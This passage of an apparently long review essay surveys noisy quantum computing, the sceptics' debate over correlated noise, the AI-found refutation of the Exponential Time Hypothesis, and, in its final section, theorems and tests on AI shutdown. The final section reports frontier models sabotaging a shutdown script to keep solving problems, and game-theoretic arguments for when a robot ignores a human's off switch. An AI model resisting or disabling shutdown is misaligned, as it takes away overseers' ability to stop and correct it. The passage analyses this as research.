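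But Jiuzhang 4.0 only approximates the ideal distribution, so Goodman and colleagues asked whether a quick approximate program could get closer. Theirs takes about 30 milliseconds per sample on 18 processor cores. They compared it with Jiuzhang 2, 3 and 4 and with a Canadian machine, Borealis, on 23 commonly used statistics, after allowing for photon loss. Judged by its worst statistic, the program came closer to the ideal than every experiment too large for exact simulation. On one Jiuzhang 2 dataset, the experiment's worst deviation was equivalent to 796 standard deviations and the program's to 1.8. (With ten million samples, even a slight bias produces a huge figure.)

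The experiments usually did worst on the simplest statistic, how often each detector clicked, which suggests that the teams had measured their own optics inaccurately. The program did worst on statistics that involve many modes. Goodman and colleagues say the experiments may still be hard to simulate, since a device can deviate from the ideal in a way that is also hard to reproduce. But their result removes the strongest evidence for an advantage, which was that the experiments matched the ideal better than any quick program could.

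### Random circuits

Google's 2019 experiment used random circuit sampling. The machine applies layers of randomly chosen gates to $n$ qubits and measures them, which gives a string of $n$ bits. Interference makes some strings likelier than others. To score a machine, experimenters calculate the ideal probability $p(x)$ of each string $x$ that it produced, and take

$$F_{\text{XEB}}=2^n\,\overline{p(x)}-1,$$

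where the bar means an average over the strings. This linear cross-entropy score is about 1 for a perfect machine and 0 for random guessing. If errors scramble the output completely, it is also the fraction of runs without an error.

The hardness argument follows the one for BosonSampling. An exact classical sampler could be used to estimate output probabilities that are #P-hard to compute for some circuits. To extend this to random circuits and imperfect samplers, theorists need to show that the probabilities are still hard to estimate to within about $2^{-n}$ for most circuits, where $n$ is the number of qubits. *A polynomial-time classical algorithm for noisy random circuit sampling* (Aharonov, Gao and colleagues, 2022) reviews the attempts. The best proof allowed an error of only about $2^{-O(m)}$, where $m$ is the number of gates. This is far smaller than the error needed, because a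 circuit has many more gates than qubits. So even the hardness of the noiseless task depends on a conjecture.

Aharonov and colleagues showed that random circuits without error correction are no longer hard for classical computers to simulate if the noise per gate stays constant. They write each output probability as a sum over "paths", each of which tracks a correlation among some of the qubits from layer to layer. A path's weight, $|s|$, is the number of qubits involved, summed over all layers. Noise of strength $\gamma$ multiplies each path's contribution by $(1-\gamma)^{|s|}$, so heavy paths contribute almost nothing, and a classical computer can add up the light ones in polynomial time.

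The mechanism is the one Kalai and Kindler found for photons. The proof assumes that the output is spread fairly evenly over the possible strings, which theorists expect once the number of layers exceeds some multiple of $\log n$. The algorithm is useless in practice because the exponent in its running time is of order $1/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the noise rate. At 0.5% noise, the time grows roughly as the 200th power of the number of qubits. Aharonov and colleagues say that their result doesn't address experiments of a fixed size.

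Real qubits also tend to fall from 1 to 0, which can make the output too uneven for that proof. *Classical simulation of noisy random circuits from exponential decay of correlation* (Lee, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that what two groups of qubits reveal about each other, once the results in between are known, falls exponentially with the distance between them. Under this condition, noise erases the effect of the early layers, and a program can sample the output of the remaining layers patch by patch.

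Lee and colleagues did not prove that real noise satisfies the condition, but simulations of 32 qubits in a line and 1,024 in a grid suggest that it does. For one type of noise on the grid, the correlations were too small to measure. The theorem also requires a fixed noise rate and a circuit laid out on a grid or similar structure, which excludes trapped-ion machines where any two qubits can interact.

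For qubits in a line, the running time is polynomial. On a flat grid it is quasi-polynomial, which is slower than any polynomial but faster than exponential. It grows as about $e^{c\,(\ln(n/\varepsilon))^4}$, where $n$ is the number of qubits, $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error and $c$ is a constant. With 100 qubits, a 10% error and $c=1$, that is nearly $10^{1000}$ steps, whereas tracking all $2^{100}$ amplitudes by brute force involves only about $10^{30}$ numbers. The true value of $c$ is unknown, so the formula can't be used to guarantee a running time for 100 qubits.

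Go, Oh and Jeong (2026), in *Hardness and Complexity Transition of Noisy Random Circuit Sampling*, located the boundary between hard and easy. For $n$ qubits and $d$ layers, noisy sampling stays as hard as the ideal task if the error rate per qubit per layer is at most of order

$$\frac{\log n}{nd}.$$

A run has about $nd$ places where an error can occur, but it can contain only about $\log n$ errors on average before the task becomes easy on some common layouts. At a fixed error rate, the number of errors grows in proportion to $nd$, so a machine that keeps growing eventually passes that limit. The hardness claim for noiseless machines is probably true, but it doesn't apply to large machines without error correction. These results leave the constants open, so they can't settle whether a particular chip with 50 or 100 qubits is past the limit.

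### Were the demonstrations bound to fail?

The philosopher of science Amit Hagar argues in *The NISQ Trap* (2026) that noisy hardware can run only shallow or highly structured circuits, and that these same properties let ordinary computers simulate them. By Hagar's count, within eighteen months every flagship demonstration but one had been reproduced on an ordinary computer, found to rest on an easy structure, or "closed" by a theorem.

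Some of the examples fit well, such as IBM's use of its processors to simulate a one-dimensional chain of magnets, a model that Hans Bethe solved exactly in 1931. Others fit only in part. In April 2026 theorists found an efficient way to simulate a trapped-ion experiment on moving electrons, but only for electrons that don't interact. They estimated that the experiment's most strongly interacting case would take about $10^{25}$ samples.

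The dispute is mainly about the demonstrations that Hagar counts as closed by theorem. These include Google's random circuit sampling on its 105-qubit Willow chip in December 2024. Hagar considers it closed by Lee and colleagues' result, although nobody has reproduced the samples. In a July 2026 blog post, *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail*, Aaronson replied that the best sampling experiments had clearly been beating every existing classical computer for about two years. He also objected that Lee and colleagues' algorithm takes time exponential in the number of layers.

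Hagar answered in the comments that this is true only of an intermediate theorem. In the main one, noise erases the effect of the early layers, so the running time no longer depends on the number of layers. Hagar is right, and Aaronson accepted the point. But the main theorem depends on an unproven condition, covers only grid-like circuits and leaves its constants unspecified, so it doesn't show that the algorithm can simulate an experiment on a particular chip. Hagar conceded that it is an open question whether current experiments are within the algorithm's practical range. The theorem doesn't cover Quantinuum's trapped-ion experiments, which Aaronson says reach cross-entropy scores of order 1, compared with 0.002 for Google in 2019.

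There is little disagreement about scaling. Aaronson wrote that near-term devices eventually become easy to simulate, and that a growing advantage requires fault tolerance, as the field has understood since the 1990s. In his view, the experiments beat classical machines in practice, though not scalably, using the exponentially many amplitudes that a fault-tolerant machine would use. That is a real achievement, but many people took "quantum supremacy" to mean more.

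The two also agree that nobody can check the largest samples directly, because calculating $p(x)$ is about as hard as faking the samples. Experimenters have to extrapolate from circuits small enough to simulate. Kalai, in *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States*, doubts even the smaller results. He reports that his team analyzed Google's 2019 data and found a substantial gap between the measured distribution and Google's own noise model.

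Hagar's one exception is Quantum Echoes, a Google experiment published in October 2025. It used up to 65 qubits to measure how a disturbance spreads through the chip. The output is a number that another quantum computer could check, so Aaronson counts it among the strongest candidates for a verifiable advantage. Google reported a 13,000-fold speed-up. Hagar points out that the team checked its values against exact answers only up to 40 qubits, and that a faster approximate method might match the device in minutes to hours per circuit, compared with 2.1 hours on the chip. Nobody can confirm that method's accuracy at 65 qubits, so the comparison remains unresolved.

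### Variational algorithms

Sampling has no obvious use, so much of the hope for practical value rested on variational algorithms. These run a short quantum circuit with adjustable gate angles and measure a score, such as the energy of a molecule. An ordinary computer then changes the angles to improve the score, and the cycle repeats. Preskill wrote in 2021 that "we just don't know yet" whether such algorithms could outperform the best classical methods.

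One obstacle has nothing to do with noise. Suppose $n$ qubits start as 0, the circuit turns qubit $i$ by an angle $\theta_i$, and the score is the probability that every qubit reads 0:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}\cos^2(\theta_i/2).$$

Each factor averages one half over random angles, so with 50 qubits the score averages $2^{-50}$, or about $10^{-15}$, and its slope in any direction is similarly tiny. From a random starting point, a million runs would almost certainly produce no all-zero result, so the optimizer would get no information about which way to turn the angles. Researchers call such a flat region a barren plateau.

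In this toy example, scoring each qubit separately solves the problem. But in 2018 Jarrod McClean and colleagues at Google proved that a wide class of deep random circuits have barren plateaus too. The typical slope shrinks exponentially with the number of qubits, so the number of runs needed to measure it grows exponentially, even on a perfect machine. Designers can avoid this with shallow circuits or a well-informed starting point, but shallow circuits are also easier to simulate on an ordinary computer.

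Hagar cites a theorem by Antonio Mele and colleagues that under a constant rate of local noise, only about the last $\log n$ layers of a typical circuit affect the measured averages, so adjusting an angle in an earlier layer changes almost nothing. Circuits can escape this limit by actively removing disorder, but that amounts to error correction.

Many teams hoped to get around noise with error mitigation, which means running a noisy circuit many times and correcting the average. The signal shrinks with every gate, so the number of runs needed grows quickly. In a simple model where any error destroys the signal, a circuit of 1,000 gates at 0.5% error needs about 20,000 times as many runs as a noiseless one. At 2,000 gates the factor is about 500 million.

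Schuster, Yin and colleagues (2024) found a more general limit in *A polynomial-time classical algorithm for noisy quantum circuits*. At a constant noise rate, if error mitigation is efficient for a circuit on most inputs, then an ordinary computer can also simulate that circuit efficiently on most inputs. This does not rule out a quantum advantage on special inputs, or at a fixed circuit size, since the result concerns how running time grows with size.

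No theorem ever guaranteed that variational algorithms would beat ordinary computers, so noise had no such guarantee to overturn. Most theorems in this area are negative, and they have described the devices fairly well. According to the review *Special Session* (2023), near-term devices with 50 to 1,000 qubits had no identified commercial application, and there were good reasons to doubt that anyone would find one at error rates of 0.1% to 1%. Aaronson is more hopeful about simulating physics. He says quantum computers now apparently provide the best available estimates for some properties of a standard two-dimensional model of interacting electrons.

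### Topological qubits

Topological qubits are meant to make most noise harmless from the start. They use anyons, collective excitations in a flat material that can behave in ways no particle in three dimensions can. Swapping two non-Abelian anyons changes the state of the whole group, and the order of the swaps matters. The group stores information jointly, so a disturbance at one place can neither reveal nor alter it. A gate consists of moving anyons around one another. Its effect depends only on how their paths wind together, so a slight wobble in a path does no damage.

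The version that Microsoft has pursued uses Majorana zero modes, states that theory predicts at the two ends of a suitable superconducting wire. The pair of ends stores whether the number of electrons they share is even or odd. In theory, the error rate falls exponentially as the wire gets longer and as the temperature drops. But this protection requires the wire to be in the right phase of matter and stray electrons to stay out, because a single one switches the number between even and odd. Loose quasiparticles, which caused the error bursts on Google's chips, can do this. Swapping Majorana modes also doesn't provide every gate a computer needs, so the machine would still need some conventional error correction.

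Showing that the modes exist has been harder. In 2018 a Microsoft-backed team led from Delft reported in *Nature* that a nanowire's electrical conductance levelled off at precisely the value theory predicts for a Majorana mode. Other physicists obtained more of the raw data and found that the published figures omitted measurements that did not fit. The team retracted the paper in 2021. Ordinary states caused by disorder in the wire can produce a similar plateau, so even a sound measurement of one would have been weak evidence.

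In February 2025 Microsoft announced Majorana 1, a chip it described as the first to run on topological qubits. In the accompanying *Nature* paper, the team showed that it could measure whether the number of electrons was even or odd, but stated that these measurements could not by themselves establish that the states were topological. The team did not swap Majorana modes or show that errors fell exponentially with wire length, which would be much stronger evidence.

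The claims were still disputed in 2026. Kalai's September 2026 paper mentions concerns about them and describes Majorana modes only as a proposed way to realize non-Abelian anyons. Kalai expects scalable quantum computers to prove impossible, so his doubt alone should not count for much. The theory of topological protection has not been refuted, but neither *Nature* paper established that a device meets the theory's premises.

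## What did the sceptics get right and wrong?

Kalai belongs to a line of sceptics that began in the first years after Shor's algorithm. The earliest doubted that anyone could protect quantum information at all. Later sceptics accepted the threshold theorem as mathematics but doubted that real noise would meet its assumptions.

### The early objections

An ordinary circuit restores slightly weak signals to a clean 0 or 1. A quantum computer's amplitudes can take any value, so there seems to be nothing to restore them to, and small errors should pile up until the result is worthless. In the mid-1990s the physicists Rolf Landauer and William Unruh questioned whether quantum information could be stable enough to compute with.

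Error correction answered the sceptics' doubts, because parity checks turn a slight rotation into either no error or a complete flip. The doubts were still useful. Kalai credits them, in *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States*, with partly motivating the work on error-correcting codes.

Serge Haroche and Jean-Michel Raimond asked in the title of a 1996 article whether quantum computing was a dream or a nightmare. Kalai lists them, with the computer scientist Leonid Levin, among those concerned about correlated errors. Every threshold proof for error correction has to assume some limit on correlations, so only measurements can resolve that concern. So far, the measurements cover machines of about a hundred qubits.

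Levin also suspected, more generally, that Shor's algorithm might depend on an unrealistic model of how much work computation takes. He compared it to a 1979 result by Adi Shamir, who showed that a computer could factor a number in very few steps if every arithmetic operation counted as one step, however long the numbers involved. But the numbers become absurdly long. Squaring 2 three hundred times, for example, gives a number with about $2^{300}$ binary digits, more than there are atoms in the visible universe.

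The threshold theorem is a good answer to sceptics who worry about precision, because gates of a fixed accuracy are enough. But the theorem assumes that errors affect only a few qubits at a time. Levin and the mathematical physicist John Baez suggested allowing for completely general errors, which could act on the whole machine like one big random operation and which no code could correct. Defenders replied that such errors are unphysical, and Kalai accepts this for very large systems. That reply is based on what physicists know about how particles interact, not on the theorem.

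### Kalai's conjecture

Kalai looked for a noise model between independent errors and one random operation on all the qubits. In *Thoughts on Noise and Quantum Computation* (2005), he proposed that errors on different qubits depend on one another in a pattern that follows the dependence between the qubits themselves. The next year he conjectured that whenever two physical qubits are entangled, noise has some probability $t$ of scrambling both together, replacing their joint state with a completely random one. He expects $t$ to be about as large as the rate at which an ordinary two-qubit gate scrambles its pair.

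Standard noise models already include such errors for two qubits that have just gone through a gate together. The conjecture differs from those models when qubits become entangled indirectly. Kalai's example starts with qubit 1 in the state $(|0\rangle+|1\rangle)/\sqrt2$ and qubits 2 and 3 in $|0\rangle$. A CNOT gate entangles qubit 1 with qubit 2, and another entangles qubit 2 with qubit 3, which gives $(|000\rangle+|111\rangle)/\sqrt2$. A suitable measurement of qubit 2 then leaves qubits 1 and 3 in the state $(|00\rangle+|11\rangle)/\sqrt2$, after a sign correction if necessary. Qubits 1 and 3 are now entangled, although they never interacted directly.

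Suppose each gate scrambles its own pair with probability $t = 0.005$, independently of the other gate. A fault in the first gate hits qubit 1 and a fault in the second hits qubit 3, so the joint error on qubits 1 and 3 requires both faults:

$$t^2 = 0.005^2 = 0.000025.$$

Kalai's conjecture puts the figure at about 0.005, which is 200 times as high.

Experimenters can't settle this by checking the quality of the final pair. In the standard model, one fault is enough to ruin the pair, and the chance of at least one fault is $2t-t^2$, or about 1%. For this state, scrambling one qubit also has exactly the same result as scrambling both. Kalai therefore proposes treating the whole procedure as a single gate between qubits 1 and 3. Experimenters would feed it 16 pairs of input states, measure the outputs, and calculate how often it scrambles both qubits together.

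Even a low rate of joint errors, if it applies to every pair of qubits, means that large groups must sometimes fail together. Kalai proves this in a simple model. In each round, noise misses a given pair with probability $1-t$, and otherwise it hits the first qubit, the second or both, with probability $t/3$ each. By his formula, with 100 qubits and $t = 0.005$, noise must hit at least 40 qubits at once in at least about one round in 1,600. With independent errors at the same rate per qubit, the probability would be about $10^{-71}$. Adding qubits hardly lowers the minimum, since noise must still hit at least 40% of them in at least one round in 1,800. If noise behaved like this, these large failures would be far too frequent for useful computation.

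Kalai reached his conjecture by trying to "reverse engineer" a condition on noise that would make fault tolerance fail, not by inferring it from measurements. He doesn't think the conjecture alone should change anyone's opinion of quantum computers, and he still considered it open in September 2026. Existing devices have enough qubits to test it, but it is difficult to isolate one kind of error from the others. He agrees with the objection that few experimenters will bother with such an unlikely idea.

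### How well his replies hold up

Critics object that noise can't depend on whether two qubits are entangled. Kalai answers that the two are linked, because whatever process entangles the qubits also exposes both to shared noise. That makes sense when the qubits interact directly. In the three-qubit example, though, something would have to carry the shared noise from qubit 1 to qubit 3, and Kalai doesn't offer a mechanism. He describes the conjecture as a constraint on the form of the noise, whatever its source.

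Another objection to Kalai is that threshold proofs already cover long-range noise. He replies, correctly, that they still exclude the noise he has in mind. Preskill's 2012 conditions, for instance, require collective noise to weaken very quickly as it involves more qubits, and Kalai finds that requirement physically questionable. However, Kalai and Greg Kuperberg proved that fault tolerance can survive noise that spreads from qubit to qubit like a disease, which removed one possible route to Kalai's conclusion. A related kind of noise that Kalai had proposed could do enough damage only if its errors depended on the computation's future as well as its past. Kuperberg thought this answered Kalai's scepticism, but Kalai disagreed.

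Critics also say that the conjecture implies physically absurd noise for a large code. Kalai answers that the code state may itself be impossible, and gives a distance-15 surface code as an example. This answer lets him set aside any theoretical argument that assumes such a state, but it also gives experimenters a clear way to test the conjecture. A distance-15 code needs about four times as many qubits as Google's chip has. If someone builds one and it performs as the surface-code law predicts, the conjecture will be very hard to defend.

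Existing codes already provide some evidence against Kalai's simple model of error bursts. The distance-7 colour code on Helios fails about five times per million cycles, which *'A new record in quantum error correction'* (Hughes, 2026) describes as a record low. If Kalai's model applied to that code, with $t$ equal to the machine's two-qubit error rate of about one in a thousand, bursts would hit at least 40% of the qubits about once in 9,000 cycles. Even if only half of those bursts caused a logical error, there would be about 55 logical errors per million cycles, roughly ten times the measured rate.

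This is a rough inference, not a published test. Kalai could reply that the model is only an illustration, and that $t$ measures only one component of the gate error and may be much smaller than the total. Google's repetition codes have far lower error rates but don't help here, because a repetition code that stores a plain 0 or 1 doesn't entangle its data qubits.

### The claim about near-term devices

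Kalai's other argument assumes only ordinary noise. It grew out of his work with Guy Kindler on photons. Later theorems supported its conclusion about scaling by showing that many noisy circuits become easy to simulate as they grow. But Kalai also applies the argument to machines of a fixed size. In an April 2026 interview with Boger, an executive at the quantum computing company QuEra, Kalai predicted that efforts to reduce gate errors "will hit a wall" before any near-term device can outperform ordinary computers.

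Kalai acknowledged to Boger that Google's 2019 sampling experiment, "if it stands, directly refutes my conjecture". He meant his claim about near-term devices, not the one about entangled pairs. He therefore disputes the experiment. One of his complaints is that Google still hasn't disclosed the accuracy of the individual gates, so outsiders can't check how it predicted the accuracy of the whole circuit.

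He has also set a modest challenge, which is to produce half a million samples from a 20-qubit random circuit with 14 layers, at a cross-entropy score above 0.2, without ordinary computation influencing the result through calibration or data selection. He sees no conclusive evidence that anyone can do this. An ideal 20-qubit circuit has only about a million output probabilities, which a laptop can calculate, so an independent laboratory with access to a good chip could settle whether the challenge can be met.

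The evidence is against Kalai on machines of a fixed size. Several laboratories, using different hardware, have reported results that should be impossible if he is right, and he has studied only some of them closely. He also told Boger that noise would never get low enough for fault tolerance, yet error-correcting codes on two kinds of hardware now work better as they get larger. He considers these results too weak so far to refute him. He hasn't said what error rate he thinks machines can't get below, so it is hard to know when a machine has passed that limit.

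### Who has to prove what?

The comments under Aaronson's July 2026 blog post soon moved from sampling experiments to fault tolerance. Hagar argued that the threshold theorem shows long computations are possible if noise behaves in a certain way. Quantum mechanics doesn't guarantee that noise behaves this way. If it did, Hagar wrote, fault tolerance would be "a corollary, not a landmark". One can therefore doubt the noise premise without doubting quantum mechanics. Hagar traces this position to a 2009 paper and a book, *The Complexity of Noise* (2010).

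Hagar is right that quantum mechanics is as compatible with a particle strike that damages thirty qubits as with an error that damages one. Hagar's proposed test is less convincing. It involves running a single qubit for a long time without echo pulses and recording how correlations in its noise decay. Exponential decay would mean that the noise is well behaved, while a slower, power-law decay, which Hagar expects on thermodynamic grounds, would be a bad sign.

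But Terhal and Burkard's theorem covers noise with unlimited memory, as long as it is weak and local, so a slow decline over time would not by itself violate the premises. The most dangerous correlations damage many qubits at once, and an experiment on one qubit can't detect them. Hagar also cited the then unexplained bursts on Google's chip as a first hint of trouble. Google's engineers have since identified radiation as a plausible cause, and Kalai explicitly excludes cosmic rays from his conjecture.

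Aaronson replied that when well-tested theories already predict the answer, it is naive to claim ignorance until someone does the decisive experiment. He compared Hagar's caution to the World Health Organization's statement in January 2020 that there was no evidence of COVID-19 spreading between people. Hagar answered that diseases spread by a well-understood mechanism, whereas no known mechanism makes noise independent. Both are partly right. Physical interactions usually weaken with distance, which is a good reason to expect most errors to be local, but it is little help in estimating how often a rare event will hit the whole chip.

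Aaronson's main argument is that a sceptic has to do more than find fault with one theorem. If quantum speed-ups are impossible, ordinary computers must be able to simulate every realistic quantum system efficiently. He asks how that simulation would work and what hides the exponentially many amplitudes. This is a strong argument against anyone who claims that nature forbids quantum computers. The threshold theorem's premises are sufficient but not known to be necessary, so their failure would not prove that no other method works.

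Aaronson's argument is weaker against Hagar, who asked whether anyone can build a fault-tolerant machine and did not claim that speed-ups are impossible. One commenter, Stewart Peterson, asked whether every system that is hard to simulate might prove impossible to build for mundane practical reasons. Aaronson's argument is about the laws of physics, so it can't rule out that a machine is physically possible but prohibitively expensive.

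Sceptics can also partly answer Aaronson's question with the theorems about simulating noisy circuits. But those theorems use simple noise models, and error correction can handle noise of that kind if it is weak enough. A complete answer would need realistic noise that defeats every code and also leaves the machine easy to simulate. Kalai conjectured in 2005 that correlated noise would do both, but he hasn't proved it.

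Kalai instead offers an analogy to human mathematicians. They find proofs using brains, which he takes to be efficient computing devices, yet nobody can write down the algorithm those brains use. Similarly, an efficient simulation of realistic quantum systems might exist without anyone knowing it. The analogy shows that his position is consistent, but it gives no reason to think the simulation exists. Elsewhere he concedes that Aaronson's demand is fair.

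The two also disagree about whether experiments have refuted the conjecture about entangled pairs. Aaronson says they have, because the accuracy of a whole circuit is close to the product of its gates' accuracies, as in the simplest noise models. Kalai replies that the circuit's accuracy measures only how often nothing goes wrong. If errors spoil 10% of runs, the accuracy is 90% whether each error damages one qubit or forty, but whether error correction works depends on how many qubits each error damages.

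Kalai is right about this. The product rule is, however, evidence against another kind of correlation, in which faults in different gates cluster in a few runs, because more runs would then be free of errors than the rule implies. The correlations that Kalai predicts would show up more clearly in parity checks, as rounds in which unusually many checks detect errors.

Kalai suggested splitting the burden of proof. Supporters would have to show that good error correction is not far beyond the reach of engineering, and sceptics would have to show that the obstacles to it reflect a physical limit. Hagar endorsed this division, which is sensible because one side's failure doesn't establish the other's claim. Supporters have made more progress. They have codes working below the threshold, though nothing yet near the size a useful machine needs. The proposed physical limit still has no experimental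 support after twenty years.

### A premise that failed outright

The argument about noise could last for decades because a physical premise can be nearly true, or true of one machine and false of another. A mathematical premise can fail in a day, as the Exponential Time Hypothesis did in October 2026. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi had introduced it in 1999.

The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether $n$ true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. Trying every setting takes about $2^n$ steps. Cleverer methods had reduced the exponent, but according to the hypothesis there is a constant $c>0$ such that every method needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps.

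Nobody had proved this, but most specialists believed it. The theorist Bill Gasarch gave the reasons in a draft from about 2024, which he published in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). Many people had tried and failed to find a faster algorithm, and he could add only his own opinion. His co-blogger, Lance Fortnow, had listed a stronger version of the hypothesis in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) among assumptions that nobody could be sure of but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove soon.

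On October 26, 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in about

$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps. Divided by $n$, the exponent shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so it eventually falls below $cn$ for any fixed $c$, and the hypothesis is false. A second refutation followed in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). AI models found both, and both have versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

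Many theorems had used the hypothesis as a premise. For example, one proves that if the hypothesis is true, finding the largest group of mutual acquaintances among $n$ people takes exponential time in the worst case. The proof is still valid, but the hypothesis is now known to be false, so the theorem gives no information about whether the problem takes exponential time. Fortnow stresses in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that such theorems' conclusions may still be true. The new algorithm doesn't speed up the travelling salesman problem, for instance, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

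Two other widely believed assumptions were disproved the same month, each by a tiny margin. One was that finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero takes at least about $n^2$ steps, and the new record is $n^{1.9992}$. The other was that finding shortest paths in a network takes at least about $n^3$ steps, and the new record is $n^{2.9995}$. Gasarch suggests using weaker assumptions, such as a minimum of about $n^{1.5}$ steps for the three-number problem, at least until AI disproves those too. Another prominent conjecture on his list, the Unique Games Conjecture, turned out to be true.

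Almost nothing has changed for people who need to solve 3-SAT. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and conditions, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), predicts that the algorithm will never beat the methods used in practice.

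The Exponential Time Hypothesis could be false yet fail only for inputs too large to exist. By contrast, the assumption of independent noise fails on real quantum chips, and Google's older ones had a burst of correlated errors about every ten seconds. Anyone relying on a conditional theorem needs to know whether its premise is true and, if not, at what scale it fails. Some formal alignment results, including the backdoor theorems, also depend on unproven beliefs about what is hard to compute.

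### Writing the premises down

Kalai suggests writing the main threshold proofs in a language like Lean, with particular attention to the constants and the assumptions about noise. A proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow from the stated premises, so a proof can't rely on an unstated assumption. Kalai argues that claims which attract billions of dollars deserve this level of scrutiny, and supporters of quantum computing could adopt his proposal without accepting any of his doubts. Researchers have already begun a Lean library for quantum information.

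The history of the theorem supports him. A checker would have immediately exposed the gap in Knill, Laflamme and Zurek's proof that Aliferis and colleagues filled in 2006. It would also show exactly which limits on correlated noise each version of the theorem needs. Even specialists now have to piece these together from papers that use different definitions.

A checker can't test whether a chip's noise meets those limits, or whether the formal statement matches what its writers meant. For the 3-SAT result, Szeider had to check the match by reading the Lean statement. It correctly stated the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound than the one in OpenAI's paper. Someone who knows how real qubits fail would need to check a formal threshold theorem in a similar way.

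## Do theorems about AI incentives describe trained models?

A theorem about incentives assumes a model of how an agent makes decisions, much as a theorem about quantum error correction assumes a model of noise. Researchers proved the best-known results between 2016 and 2022, before AI agents could do much work on their own. Language models now write software and operate computers with little supervision, so researchers can compare them with the agents in the theorems.

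A theorem about AI incentives can correctly predict a behaviour but be wrong about its cause, and it may not predict how often the behaviour will occur. The surface-code law gave experimenters a number to measure, Λ, but most incentive theorems only identify the best action for an idealized agent.

### A robot that accepts an off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would let a person switch it off. According to an older argument, almost any goal gives a machine a reason to resist, even if the machine has no survival instinct. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the paper, had summarized this argument as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

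In the game, the robot moves first. It can carry out an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's only aim is to benefit the human, but it doesn't know how much the action is worth to her. Switching the robot off is worth 0 to her.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth $0.6\times10-0.4\times10=2$ on average. If the robot waits and the human always chooses correctly, she allows the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad, so waiting is worth $0.6\times10+0.4\times0=6$ on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

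Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability $e$. Deferring is worth

$$0.6(1-e)\times10-0.4e\times10=6-10e,$$

which falls to 2 at $e=0.4$. Above that error rate, the robot does better by ignoring her.

The limit depends on the robot's confidence. If it thinks the action is good with probability $p$, where $p$ is above one half, acting is worth $20p-10$ and deferring is worth $10(p-e)$. Deferring is better only if $e<1-p$, so the human must be wrong less often than the robot expects to be. A robot that is 99% sure should ignore anyone who errs more than 1% of the time, and a completely certain robot has no reason to defer to anyone who ever errs. The calculation is the same whether or not the confidence is justified.

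Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a robot can be right to refuse to be switched off. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, should not give the child an off switch. Designers also can't simply make the robot very uncertain about what people want, because that makes it less useful. In their model, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, gather the information, and decide for itself.

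Later theorists weakened the assumptions about human error, much as quantum computing theorists had weakened the assumption of independent noise. The original paper assumed that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that the human errs mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions typically unrealistic and solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human is imperfectly rational, a robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain.

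All these versions still assume that the robot is trying to maximize the human's benefit and treats her decision as evidence about what benefits her. Developers don't program a language model with that objective. They train it on text and then reward good answers, and what objective the model ends up with is an open question.

Another theorem changes that part of the description and reaches the opposite conclusion. In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under six conditions, an agent that expects to prefer the outcome of staying on will reliably stop people from pressing the button. One condition is that the agent doesn't care whether it interfered with the button, only about what happens afterwards. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an urgent request to stop is itself evidence that carrying on would be harmful. An agent that cared about people's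 preferences would take that evidence into account, as the robot in the off-switch game does. Both theorems can be valid, so the dispute is about which kind of agent developers will build.

### What shutdown tests have found

In the best-known test, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

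Instructions to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate also fell to 2% when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), which compares these tests with the off-switch game, reports that most models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, even though developers usually put their standing orders there and intend them to take precedence over the user's message.

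Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected the original instructions were ambiguous, since the models were told both to finish the problems and to accept shutdown. They found that clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in three models, even when the models were told that a more capable system would replace them.

This is good evidence against a survival instinct, but the older argument never assumed one. A model that disables a script to finish its maths problems behaves much like Russell's coffee-fetching robot. The results are harder to reconcile with the off-switch game, in which a robot's willingness to defer depends on its own uncertainty and the human's reliability. Schlatter and colleagues changed the models' behaviour by rewording the prompt, which didn't obviously change either of these. A defender of the game could reply that clearer wording is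 better evidence of what the human wants. The test can't settle this because it didn't measure what the models believed.

Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about catastrophic risk from the test. It used a single task in which nobody came to harm, and most of the persistent resistance came from one model. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) have since answered part of that criticism by testing a wider range of tasks. In *ShutdownMod*, they took records of AI agents at work, inserted a shutdown request at some point, and asked a model to continue from there. They ran 63,000 trials with seven models, drawing on two software benchmarks and a set of real developers' conversations. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from the authorized operator.

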